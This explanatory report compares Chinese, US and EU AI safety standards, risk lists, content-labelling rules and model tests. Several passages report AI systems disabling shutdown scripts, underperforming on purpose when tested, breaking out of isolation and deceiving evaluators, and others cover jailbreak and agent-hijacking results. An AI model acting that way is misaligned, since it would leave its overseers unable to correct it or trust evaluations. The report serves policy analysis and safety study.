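# Interoperability of Chinese and Western AI safety standards and evaluations

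## What interoperability means and who sets the rules

China, the United States and the European Union each have documents that list AI risks and set out how developers should test for them. Interoperability is the degree to which a company or government can use work done under one of these sets of rules to satisfy another. For example, a developer that has tested a model for the Chinese authorities might want to give the same results to an EU regulator instead of testing again.

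Interoperability matters in practice because AI models cross borders more easily than the rules that govern them. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models (the learned numbers that a computer needs to run them), and a firm in Texas or Bavaria can download these and build a product on them. The same model can then be subject to Chinese, US and EU rules. Where these rules are incompatible, each side either repeats the others' tests or does without their findings.

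Officials in several countries want interoperability, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. In September 2024 the Chinese government published a plan that supports "global, interoperable AI risk assessment frameworks, standards and governance", according to AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, used the word more narrowly in *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, which announced that the two countries had achieved interoperability by completing a table that matches their frameworks to each other. The Policy Network on AI, a group attached to the UN's Internet Governance Forum, uses the term most broadly. Its draft *AI Governance, Interoperability, and Good practices* (2024) applies it to any way in which efforts to regulate AI could work together.

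### Four levels

It helps to split the word into four levels: shared terms, crosswalks, comparable tests and mutual recognition.

Two bodies have shared terms when they mean the same thing by words such as "incident" or "high risk", even if they disagree on what to do about either. International standards bodies publish vocabularies for this purpose. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adapts its definition of an AI system partly from one of these vocabularies. In August 2024, the Brookings Institution in Washington and a centre at Tsinghua University published a glossary of AI terms for China and the United States, though a glossary does not commit anyone to any test.

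A crosswalk is a table that matches the items of one framework to those of another. FPF's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* describes it as a guide to how adopting one framework can help meet the criteria of the other. Its makers have to agree on content as well as words, because someone has to read both documents and judge which requirements are equivalent.

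Comparable tests need a procedure precise enough for someone else to repeat. Two frameworks may both include a check of whether users can persuade a model to ignore its safeguards, and a crosswalk will list the two checks in the same row. But one side may use a few hundred English prompts and human graders, while the other uses several thousand Chinese prompts and a grading model. For the scores to be comparable, the testers must agree on the model version, prompts, number of attempts and scoring rule.

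Mutual recognition is an agreement by which each side accepts the other's test results or certificates. In addition to everything above, it requires a regulator to have the legal power to act on a result it did not produce, and to trust that result enough to use the power, even when the two sides' tests are identical. In practice, this takes a named body whose results count, a check on that body's competence, and a procedure for handling results that turn out to be wrong. There must be a requirement that somebody can pass or fail, but the two sides' rules can differ, because a laboratory in one country can test against the other country's rules.

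Rival countries will probably find some kinds of interoperability easier to achieve than others. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards (2024)*, a policy brief, rates a group that includes both the United States and China as best suited to process and management standards, such as incident response plans. In its ratings, safety thresholds and product tests are better suited to countries that already have similar values and risk tolerance. These ratings are the brief's own judgement and aren't based on any record of US-Chinese standards work, but they are consistent with what Singapore has achieved so far.

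### How far Singapore has got

Singapore has worked on the first three levels with a wide range of partners. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) runs AI Verify, a voluntary framework that companies use to test their own AI systems. In October 2023, IMDA and NIST published a crosswalk between AI Verify and the American risk management framework.

Under the American item GOVERN 1, for example, an organisation's policies and procedures for managing AI risk should be in place, transparent and effective. In one row, NIST (2023) matched this item to seventeen entries from Singapore's AI Verify, under nine headings that include safety, security, fairness and data governance. A company that has done all seventeen checks has a good deal of evidence for GOVERN 1, but reporting only that it satisfies GOVERN 1 would not show that it had done any particular one of them.

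In May 2025, NIST (2025) and IMDA produced a second table, which matches AI Verify to NIST's companion document on generative AI. The AI Verify Foundation, which IMDA set up, expects the mapping to make it easier for businesses in both countries to meet their AI safety obligations. The crosswalk reduces paperwork, but NIST issues no certificate under its framework, so there is no American result for Singapore to recognise.

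ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, comes closer, because outside auditors can certify a company against it. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* includes a table mapping the standard to the American framework. West, Hubbard and Friedman, of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, compared both with AI Verify and found that the three complement one another. EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* reports that Singapore has adopted the standard nationally and runs an accreditation programme for it.

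Singapore has also tried to make tests comparable through the international network of government AI safety institutes that formed in 2024. American, British and Singaporean testers ran a first joint exercise that year on one of Meta's open-weight models. In 2025 Singapore helped lead a larger exercise, in which institutes put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages. Both human annotators and a grading model scored the answers. A third exercise dealt with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools. The purpose each time was to find out where methods differ, and no government committed to accepting another's scores. Mandarin was among the ten languages, but no Chinese institute belonged to the network.

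Chinese scientists helped write the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in May 2025. More than a hundred researchers and officials had met in Singapore the month before, and the planning committee included Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University as well as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The document sorts research problems into assessing risk, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of systems after release. It gives Chinese and Western researchers a common agenda and some common terms, but it does not bind any government or specify any tests.

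Singapore has done little else as a broker with China. In a comparison of national systems, the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions found no formal crosswalk for China's rules, and NIST's published tables match its framework to Singaporean, European and international documents. Singapore can still push for common test methods in SC 42, the international AI standards committee, which includes Chinese delegates, and it did so at the committee's April 2026 plenary. But it cannot give Chinese tests legal effect in Europe or vice versa, because only the authorities that administer those laws can do that.

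### China

The best-known Chinese document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, is not binding. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, issued version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the new version updates its risk classification and adjusts the countermeasures, but keeps the basic plan of the 2024 and 2025 versions.

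The framework matters mostly for the standards that follow from it. Version 2.0 introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious. In *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European industry, expected the grades to lead to a series of new national and sector standards. It pointed to one already in preparation on classifying and grading AI applications. Chinese national standards are either compulsory or recommended, but officials can give a recommended standard force in practice by judging companies' applications against it.

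The binding duty comes instead from the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023. A company that offers the public in mainland China a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration. The assessment includes content security, which requires that output contain nothing the state prohibits. The duty applies to the service, not the model weights. A European firm that downloads a Chinese model therefore receives no official finding about the product it builds with it.

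### The United States

The central American document, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), is also voluntary. It sorts an organisation's work into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (identify the context and the risks), measure (assess them) and manage (act on them). NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023 and is revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

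The revision will also affect the crosswalks. GOVERN 3, which concerns workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, has its own row in tables such as the NIST crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42005, a standard on assessing the impact of AI systems. If NIST rewrites or drops GOVERN 3, those tables will need updating.

A centre inside NIST tests the most advanced American and foreign models, according to the House Science Committee (2026). The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CDO Magazine reported the change along with the Commerce Secretary's complaint that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre's more recent publications, including NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), use the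 name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The new name comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, so for now the new term covers the same systems. Even so, anyone comparing American documents with foreign ones has to keep track of two vocabularies. NIST hopes its draft guidance on attacks against these systems will establish "a common language" for the field, and it wrote the guidance in the new terms (NIST, 2026).

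The US government has added to the voluntary rules without making them compulsory. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government information about their most capable models. ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the order's plan for benchmarks of models' cyber capabilities, and Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) notes that the order does not require companies to share anything. Officials finished the testing framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Until it is released, outsiders cannot match their own tests to it.

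Industry may set some of the standards instead. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the government may let leading developers form a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. NIST continues to publish drafts openly, and in November it asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), its guidance on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do.

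### The European Union

The EU has a binding law, the AI Act of 2024, though much of it does not yet apply. Amendments adopted in 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

| Date | What starts to apply |
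|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; enforcement of the rules already applicable |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans added in 2026; transparency duty for certain content-generating systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in the uses that Annex III lists |
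| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains that the added bans concern uses such as non-consensual intimate deepfakes. As of December 2026, the law is already in force for makers of large general-purpose models, but the main requirements for companies that sell high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, are still a year away.

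Harmonised standards are meant to turn the Act's general language into requirements an engineer can check. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. The European Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points companies to the GPAI Code, a voluntary code of practice they can use to show they meet their duties, but following it does not give them the same presumption.

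In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers the 2026 changes more cosmetic than real and thinks Brussels mainly gave itself more time. Because of the delay, foreign standards bodies can still try to influence the unfinished texts, but nobody can match a Chinese or American test to a European standard that does not yet exist.

The TC260 Framework, the AI RMF and the GPAI Code are all voluntary, so a crosswalk between them needs no legal permission. Chinese filing and the AI Act are compulsory, and neither has a counterpart among the US federal documents described above. The Policy Network on AI counts this mix of binding and non-binding rules among the main sources of friction. It hinders mutual recognition most, because each side must have something to offer in return.

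### One word for safety and security

Translation adds another difficulty because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety", which English speakers mostly use for protection against accidents and unintended harm, and "security", which means protection against attackers. Xinhua's report uses this word both in the name of TC260, a "cybersecurity" committee in English, and in the title of the committee's "AI Safety" framework. Concordia AI sometimes writes "safety/security", as in its report on the internet regulator's plans for "safety/security bottom lines".

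AI Verify puts safety and security under separate headings, and NIST treats "safe" and "secure and resilient" as different characteristics of a trustworthy system. A Chinese item about *anquan* could belong under either or both, so a translator who picks one English word partly decides where the item goes in a crosswalk. Classifying the item by the harm it is meant to prevent, and by who or what would cause that harm, avoids relying on the label, though it is slow.

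Test results carry the same risk. The word *anquan* also covers content security, so a report that a model passed its *anquan* assessment may concern data theft, help with weapons or forbidden political speech. English readers will tend to think of weapons if the translation says "safety", and of hackers or the state if it says "security". Without a breakdown by item, the overall result cannot be treated as a safety score in the Western sense.

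German *Sicherheit*, like Chinese *anquan*, can mean either safety or security. The German text of the AI Act still works as law because its articles spell out what companies must do. Definitions could resolve the ambiguity of *anquan* in the same way. They would not settle whether political content belongs on a list of AI risks, because the governments disagree about that even though they understand each other well enough.

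## How the risk lists and technical standards compare

Political content is a small part of the Chinese list of AI risks. An American or European engineer would recognise most of the other entries, such as invented facts, biased training data and leaked personal information. The lists differ more in how they sort risks and in how serious a risk must become before anyone has to act on it.

### The Chinese list

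TC260 sorts risks by their source. Inherent risks lie in the models, algorithms, data and computing equipment themselves. Application risks come from people using or misusing the technology. Derivative risks are the wider effects on employment, the environment, education and ethics.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) had only two classes of risk, inherent and application, although Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes it as having all three. It did cover the most severe dangers, including help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, automated cyberattacks, and a future in which AI acquires resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from humans. It classed the last of these as an ethical risk and listed it directly after changes in attitudes to employment, fertility and education.

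In version 2.0 of its framework (2025), TC260 added the derivative class and gave loss of control more weight. Preventing loss of control became one of the framework's governing principles (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). The proposed countermeasures include circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, according to Sheehan and Singer (2025) in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. They also write that the framework contains China's first authoritative discussion of the risks of open-weight models.

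Version 2.0 has five grades of risk, which SESEC translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Assessors choose a grade based on the setting, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. Sheehan and Singer call the scheme "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic", and TC260 leaves it to each sector's regulators to adapt.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) pays much more attention to AI agents and robots. For agents, it lists stolen identities, excessive permissions, hijacked tools and corrupted memory, and it warns that an agent with a legitimate task may decide on its own to attack a computer system. For robots, it lists faulty sensors, injuries to people and failures that spread through a group of machines. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng calls this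 attention to agents and robots a structural shift in AI governance.

Version 3.0 also covers models that deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. TC260 cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, underperformed on purpose once they recognised a test, or broke out of isolation to improve their scores and intruded into real systems outside. TC260 treats such behaviour as an inherent risk and warns that it makes safety evaluations less reliable.

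### The American and European lists

NIST's generative AI profile, AI 600-1, dates from July 2024 and names twelve risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) information or capabilities
- confabulation, meaning invented facts
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias and homogenisation
- human-AI configuration, which includes relying on a system too much
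- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration

According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), NIST offers more than two hundred suggested actions to go with them.

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by how they are used. Article 5 bans some practices, including social scoring and most live facial recognition by police in public places. Annex III lists eight areas in which AI systems normally count as high-risk, among them employment, education, law enforcement and migration.

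The GPAI Code adds four systemic risks for the most capable general-purpose models: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the Code, which also covers security measures and incident reporting.

Because TC260 sorts risks by source and Western bodies mostly sort them by harm or use, an entry in one list often corresponds to parts of several entries in another. NIST puts both attacks on a model and attacks carried out with one under information security, while TC260 counts the former as inherent risks and the latter as application risks. Because of this mismatch, *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for AI auditors, maps version 2.0 of the TC260 framework to only four of its own categories, where clear equivalents were found.

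### A small crosswalk

The table below matches entries by the harm they are meant to prevent. The Chinese column draws on all three versions of the framework.

| Risk | TC260 Framework | NIST generative AI profile | AI Act or GPAI Code | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | Nuclear, biological, chemical and missile knowledge | CBRN information or capabilities | Code: CBRN | Same harm, no shared threshold |
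| Cyberattack | Spread of attack capabilities; attacks by agents on their own initiative | Part of information security | Code: cyber offence | Same harm, no shared threshold |
| Loss of control | AI escaping human control | No entry of its own | Code: loss of control | China and EU only; similar harm, no shared threshold |
| Invented facts | Hallucination | Confabulation | Act: accuracy of high-risk systems | Same problem, no shared threshold |
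| Mass manipulation | "Cognitive warfare" | Information integrity | Code: harmful manipulation | Partial |
| Prohibited political content | "Ideological security"; illegal output | None | None | None |
| Foreign export controls | Supply-chain risk | None | None | None |
| Live facial recognition by police | No close counterpart | None | Act: ban with exceptions | None |

Weapons assistance is probably the easiest risk to match, because all three sides describe nearly the same event, in which someone without expert training uses a model to get closer to acquiring a weapon. But in version 2.0, TC260 called this risk "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of such weapons, so a translator who matched entries by keyword would put it in the wrong row.

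Definitions of loss of control match less closely. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese literature. It distinguishes two senses: a machine failing to operate as intended, and humans losing the ability to manage it. The GPAI Code is closer to the second sense, because it concerns people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A factory robot that malfunctions but still responds to its stop button could count as out of control in the first sense but not under the Code's description.

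Export controls are the easiest unmatched item to handle. TC260 objects to countries using them to cut off chips, software and tools, clearly referring to the United States. In version 1.0, it also told Chinese developers to comply with export control requirements when providing models abroad. But no laboratory tests a model for its exposure to a trade embargo, so leaving this row of a crosswalk blank would not affect any test result.

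Political content is harder to isolate. China's Interim Measures prohibit output that incites subversion of state power or damages the country's image, among other things. The two sides could not exclude this content by skipping a single entry, because TC260 also refers to "illegal information" within technical entries. Version 3.0, for example, defines an injection attack as tricking a model into bypassing its safeguards and producing illegal information. Western engineers know this attack well, but what counts as a successful one depends on Chinese law. To share such an entry, both sides would have to separate the method of attack from the content the attacker wants.

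Facial recognition poses the opposite problem, because two laboratories could agree exactly on how accurate a face-matching system is while their governments disagreed on whether police should use it at all. The AI Act allows police in the EU to use facial recognition to identify people live in public places only in narrow cases, such as a search for a missing person. Chinese rules in force since June 2025 limit how organisations may use facial recognition, but the Personal Information Protection Law expressly allows identification equipment in public places where public security requires it.

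### When a risk calls for action

A threshold is the level a risk can reach before someone has to respond. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) report that leading AI companies define thresholds by capability and must apply specified safeguards once a model reaches a stated level. They also found that companies often leave their reasons for choosing a threshold implicit, and do not explain how test results translate into the severity and likelihood of harm.

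None of the matches in the table includes a shared threshold. On weapons, TC260 advises developers to keep sensitive data out of training, and NIST suggests actions for organisations to consider. The GPAI Code goes further by requiring each company to define risk levels in advance and decide which it will accept. METR (2025), an American organisation that evaluates advanced models, wrote an example policy for doing this, with a structured process for deciding whether to proceed. Because each company chooses its own levels, even two signatories of the Code can have different thresholds.

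The AI Act sets one numerical threshold, presuming that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. This threshold determines which developers have the extra duties, but it does not set a limit on how much help a model may give with a pathogen.

The Chinese grades do not match the Act's categories either. A tool that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk under the Act, whether a bakery or a national employer uses it. Under TC260's factors, the bakery's tool could get a lower grade because of its smaller scale. A table that equated "major risk" with "high-risk" would therefore be wrong for many systems.

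### The scientists' red lines

Chinese and Western scientists have tried to agree on limits directly. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between them, produced a statement in Beijing in March 2024 whose signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. It sets out five red lines:

- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
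- None should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- None should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
- None should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- None should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four.

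This is the closest thing to a joint Chinese-Western list of frontier risks. It overlaps with three of the GPAI Code's four systemic risks and with the dangers TC260 listed six months later. It leaves out political content, which suggests that Chinese and Western experts can discuss severe risks without first settling their dispute over political content.

The red lines are incomplete as thresholds, though. The signatories did not say how large a loss must be to count as serious, or how much help to a weapons designer counts as substantial. They also did not say what counts as approval when an AI system writes part of the code for its successor. Approval could mean a signature on each change or one decision to start the project.

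The line on deception is particularly hard to apply. The incidents in TC260's third framework look like evidence that models are approaching it, but they are only the cases that somebody noticed. A model that consistently misled its evaluators would leave few such reports. The statement includes no test for this kind of deception and no body to judge whether a model has crossed a line.

Later meetings addressed some of these gaps. In Venice in September 2024, participants called on developers to show that their models are safe and on states to work on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they asked for red lines specific enough to verify. They still did not give numbers, and scientists who sign in a personal capacity cannot commit their governments to any.

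### SC 42 and the management standard

Formal standards bodies are slower, but their standards have more practical effect. SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. China has since adopted it as a recommended national standard, so auditors in Shenzhen and Munich can work from largely the same requirements.

To meet those requirements, an organisation must assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems, keep records and correct its mistakes. The standard calls for an impact assessment without listing the kinds of risk to assess, as *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* points out. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) similarly criticises the standard for lacking a mature set of controls for specific threats to AI systems.

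This openness lets both China and Western countries use the standard, but it also limits what a certificate proves. A company in Beijing that assesses the risk of forbidden political speech and one in Berlin that assesses the risk of discrimination in hiring can both pass the same audit, even though neither has examined the other's main concern.

European standards bodies decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough for the AI Act, so they wrote a separate quality management standard. ISO/IEC 42001 mostly deals with risks to an organisation and its objectives, although it also covers effects on others. The Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and it places duties on the provider of each high-risk system. A company can manage its own legal and financial risks competently and still, for example, sell a recruitment tool that discriminates.

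SC 42 is a good candidate for neutral ground because each national standards body has one vote, and delegates from China, the United States and Europe already work on the same drafts. They can also agree on terms and procedures without endorsing one another's laws.

People who see the committee as a contest for influence can point to its origins. The American standards institute ANSI runs the secretariat, the first plenary was in Beijing, and the first chair worked for Huawei. Companies that shape a standard can include methods in it that suit their own products, and everyone else then has to adapt.

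Each view is right about a different kind of standard. ISO/IEC 42001 is so general that it gives no country much of an advantage. Competition should matter more when SC 42 writes detailed test methods, because the choice of language, benchmark or pass mark can favour particular models. The committee may also be too slow for the most advanced systems. International standards usually come up for review about every five years, and Ziosi and colleagues note that the existing risk standards were not written with frontier AI in mind.

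### One image under three sets of rules

Labels for AI-generated content are a more practical test of interoperability, because the requirements are specific enough to try on a single file. They also show how quickly Chinese guidance can lead to standards that are in effect. TC260 drafted a plan for AI safety standards four months after the first framework, and some of the labelling standards were in effect by October 2025, as Sheehan and Singer reported. Jiang quotes the cybersecurity professor Hong Yanqing, who considers the Chinese approach to labelling in line with those of the United States and the EU. The approaches share an aim but use different formats.

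Suppose a German magazine uses a Chinese image generator, available in both markets, to make a realistic picture of Hamburg harbour under water. The picture is 2,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high. The magazine wants to publish it on its website and on a Chinese social media platform.

China's compulsory standard GB 45438-2025, in force since September 2025, requires a visible label and a hidden one. The visible label goes at an edge or corner of the picture, in characters at least 5% as high as the shortest side, or 50 pixels for this picture. It must include "AI" or the Chinese equivalent, plus the Chinese word for "generated" or "synthesised". The hidden label goes in the AIGC field of the file's metadata and records that AI made the picture, which service produced it and a reference number.

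Article 50 of the AI Act divides the work differently. The company that provides the generator must mark its output in a form that machines can read and detect. The magazine must disclose that the picture is artificial, because it could pass for a photograph of a real place. Most German readers would not understand a label in Chinese, but a bilingual one could serve both audiences.

The Act also requires the machine-readable mark to be robust, as far as technically feasible. Metadata alone is weak because a screenshot removes it. The first draft of the EU's code of practice on marking, from December 2025, therefore combined signed metadata with an invisible watermark, a pattern in the pixels that software can detect. The Chinese standard encourages watermarks without requiring them, so adding one does not conflict with it.

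C2PA, an open format from a coalition of technology and media companies, can provide the signed metadata. Software that uses C2PA attaches a record of which tool made the image and how it was edited, then signs this record together with a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If someone later changes the file, the hash no longer matches and a checking program reports the change.

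One file can satisfy all three if the generator puts in the visible label and the watermark, fills in the AIGC field, and adds the C2PA signature last. Writing the Chinese metadata after signing will normally invalidate the signature.

When the magazine uploads the picture, Chinese rules require the platform to add its own name and reference number to the metadata. This changes the file, so the C2PA check fails even though nobody has tampered with the image. The platform could prevent this by signing a new C2PA record that refers to the old one, but Chinese law does not require it to.

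A picture from a European generator that uses only C2PA lacks the AIGC field that platforms in China look for. If the user does not declare the picture as AI-generated but the platform detects signs that it is, the rules require the platform to label it "suspected", even though the file contains a signed statement of how it was made. Software could fairly easily copy the facts from one format to the other, but the platform would still need to decide whose signatures to trust.

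## Whether safety test results can be compared

A program that checks an image file for a label will give the same result in China and in Europe. The results of language model safety tests depend more on the tester, who chooses the questions, decides what counts as a bad answer and sets how many bad answers are too many. Chinese and American testers make some of these choices differently, only partly for political reasons.

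### How China tests a generative AI service

The main Chinese test comes from GB/T 45654-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). This recommended national standard took effect in November 2025 and supports the filing procedure for public services. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped draft it. The standard also covers areas such as training data and user complaints, but its test of model output is the part most like a Western safety evaluation.

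The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harm to the national image
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and invasion of privacy
- two failures that matter in sensitive services such as medical information: grossly inaccurate answers and useless ones

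The test of a model's output then has four steps:

1. The company writes at least 2,000 questions that could draw out bad answers. They must cover all 31 risks and every language the service supports, with at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others.
2. It writes at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and at least 500 that it must not refuse.
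3. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random from the first set and judge the answers by hand. They also check the answers to at least 1,000 questions with software. In both checks, at least 90% of answers must be free of all 31 risks.
4. Testers draw at least 300 questions from each of the other two sets. The model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer.

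The company must update all three sets at least once a month. The questions a model must answer cover subjects including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot that refuses to discuss Chinese history fails.

Under the 95% requirement, a model may answer at most 15 questions in a sample of 300 that it should refuse. A model that would answer 5% of such questions in the long run has about a 57% chance of passing a random test of 300, and one that would answer 7% still passes about one time in ten. Two competent laboratories could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model by chance.

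The 90% pass mark also applies to all 31 risks combined. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern separatism, about 25 of them will appear in a random sample of 1,000. A model could fail all 25 and still score 97.5%. Passing therefore doesn't show that a model is safe on any particular risk, even a political one.

### What the American tests found

CAISI, the American government's testing centre, compares Chinese models with American ones and does not set a pass mark. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results CAISI published in September 2025 for three DeepSeek models and four American models on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that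 DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey malicious instructions designed to divert them from the user's task.

The evaluation also measured how often models repeated what CAISI considered inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. It used 190 open-ended questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. Ticong's (2025) *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models.

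In December 2025, CAISI published a similar measure for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Kimi agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI had expanded its question set since its DeepSeek report and warned readers not to compare the two reports, so the results don't show that Kimi repeats propaganda twice as often as DeepSeek. On the new questions, Kimi scored about the same in Chinese as an older DeepSeek model.

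CAISI did not include a narrative score in its next three assessments of Chinese models. The first covered only the capabilities and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) put about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also examined the model's safeguards. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked, and the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking. But it refused none of the ten tasks that required it to develop working attacks on software. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but more often than American ones.

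The third assessment, of Kimi K3, was a joint project with the UK AI Security Institute. CAISI (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

### Two questions under both regimes

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot what soldiers did around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. An accurate answer would say that they killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands, but a Chinese grader would probably mark this as harming the national image. A Chinese grader may accept an answer that defends the crackdown as necessary for stability, but CAISI's measure is designed to detect this kind of narrative.

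The chatbot could also refuse to answer, which would pass in China if the question is one it must refuse. A refusal might also do well on a simple count of CCP narratives because it repeats no talking points, but it would fail any test that requires an accurate answer. An answer that informs the user cannot satisfy both governments.

A request for instructions to make a pathogen spread more easily is a much simpler case, because refusal is the right answer under both regimes. The Chinese standard does not name biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control among its 31 risks, but a company can include the request under terrorism or illegal content. CAISI would count a detailed answer as a failure of the model's safeguards.

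Chinese and Western safety tests differ in how many mistakes they tolerate. A model can pass the Chinese test after answering 15 of 300 questions that it should have refused, and several of those could be about pathogens. A 5% error rate may be tolerable for insults, but even one correct set of instructions for a biological weapon could be too many.

### Leaving out the political questions

Chinese and Western testers can run political and frontier-risk questions separately and exchange only the frontier-risk results. CAISI's 2026 assessments, for example, report on hacking without a political score. Testers could therefore share some results even if, as the Tiananmen example suggests, content control makes their full evaluations incompatible.

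The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated institute that tests AI models, found that Chinese and foreign benchmarks use overlapping approaches, according to AI Safety in China. But it also found that foreign benchmarks focus more on frontier risks, while Chinese ones focus more on compliance with domestic laws and values.

Combined pass marks are one obstacle to separating results by risk. A foreign regulator can learn almost nothing about a service's biology or hacking risks from a statement that it met GB/T 45654. Releasing results question by question would help only if the company had included enough questions about frontier risks, which the standard does not require.

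It may also be hard to confine political training to political questions. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* asked models about sensitive subjects in other countries, such as human rights and ethnic minorities. Kimi switched to CCP messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter, regardless of the country's relations with China. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove this kind of political guidance.

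Both studies concern political answers, so they do not show that hacking or biology scores are unreliable. A tester could check whether political training affects technical results by asking for the same code twice, once for a hospital in Lyon and once for a hospital in Lhasa, and seeing whether the code for Lhasa is worse.

Content control can also extend to a model's reasoning, the text it writes before answering. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), CAICT and the Chinese company Ant Group found sensitive material in 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning and called this a new type of content security risk. Safety researchers read the same text for signs of deception. If developers train a model to keep forbidden subjects out of its reasoning, the text may become a less reliable record of how the model reached its answer.

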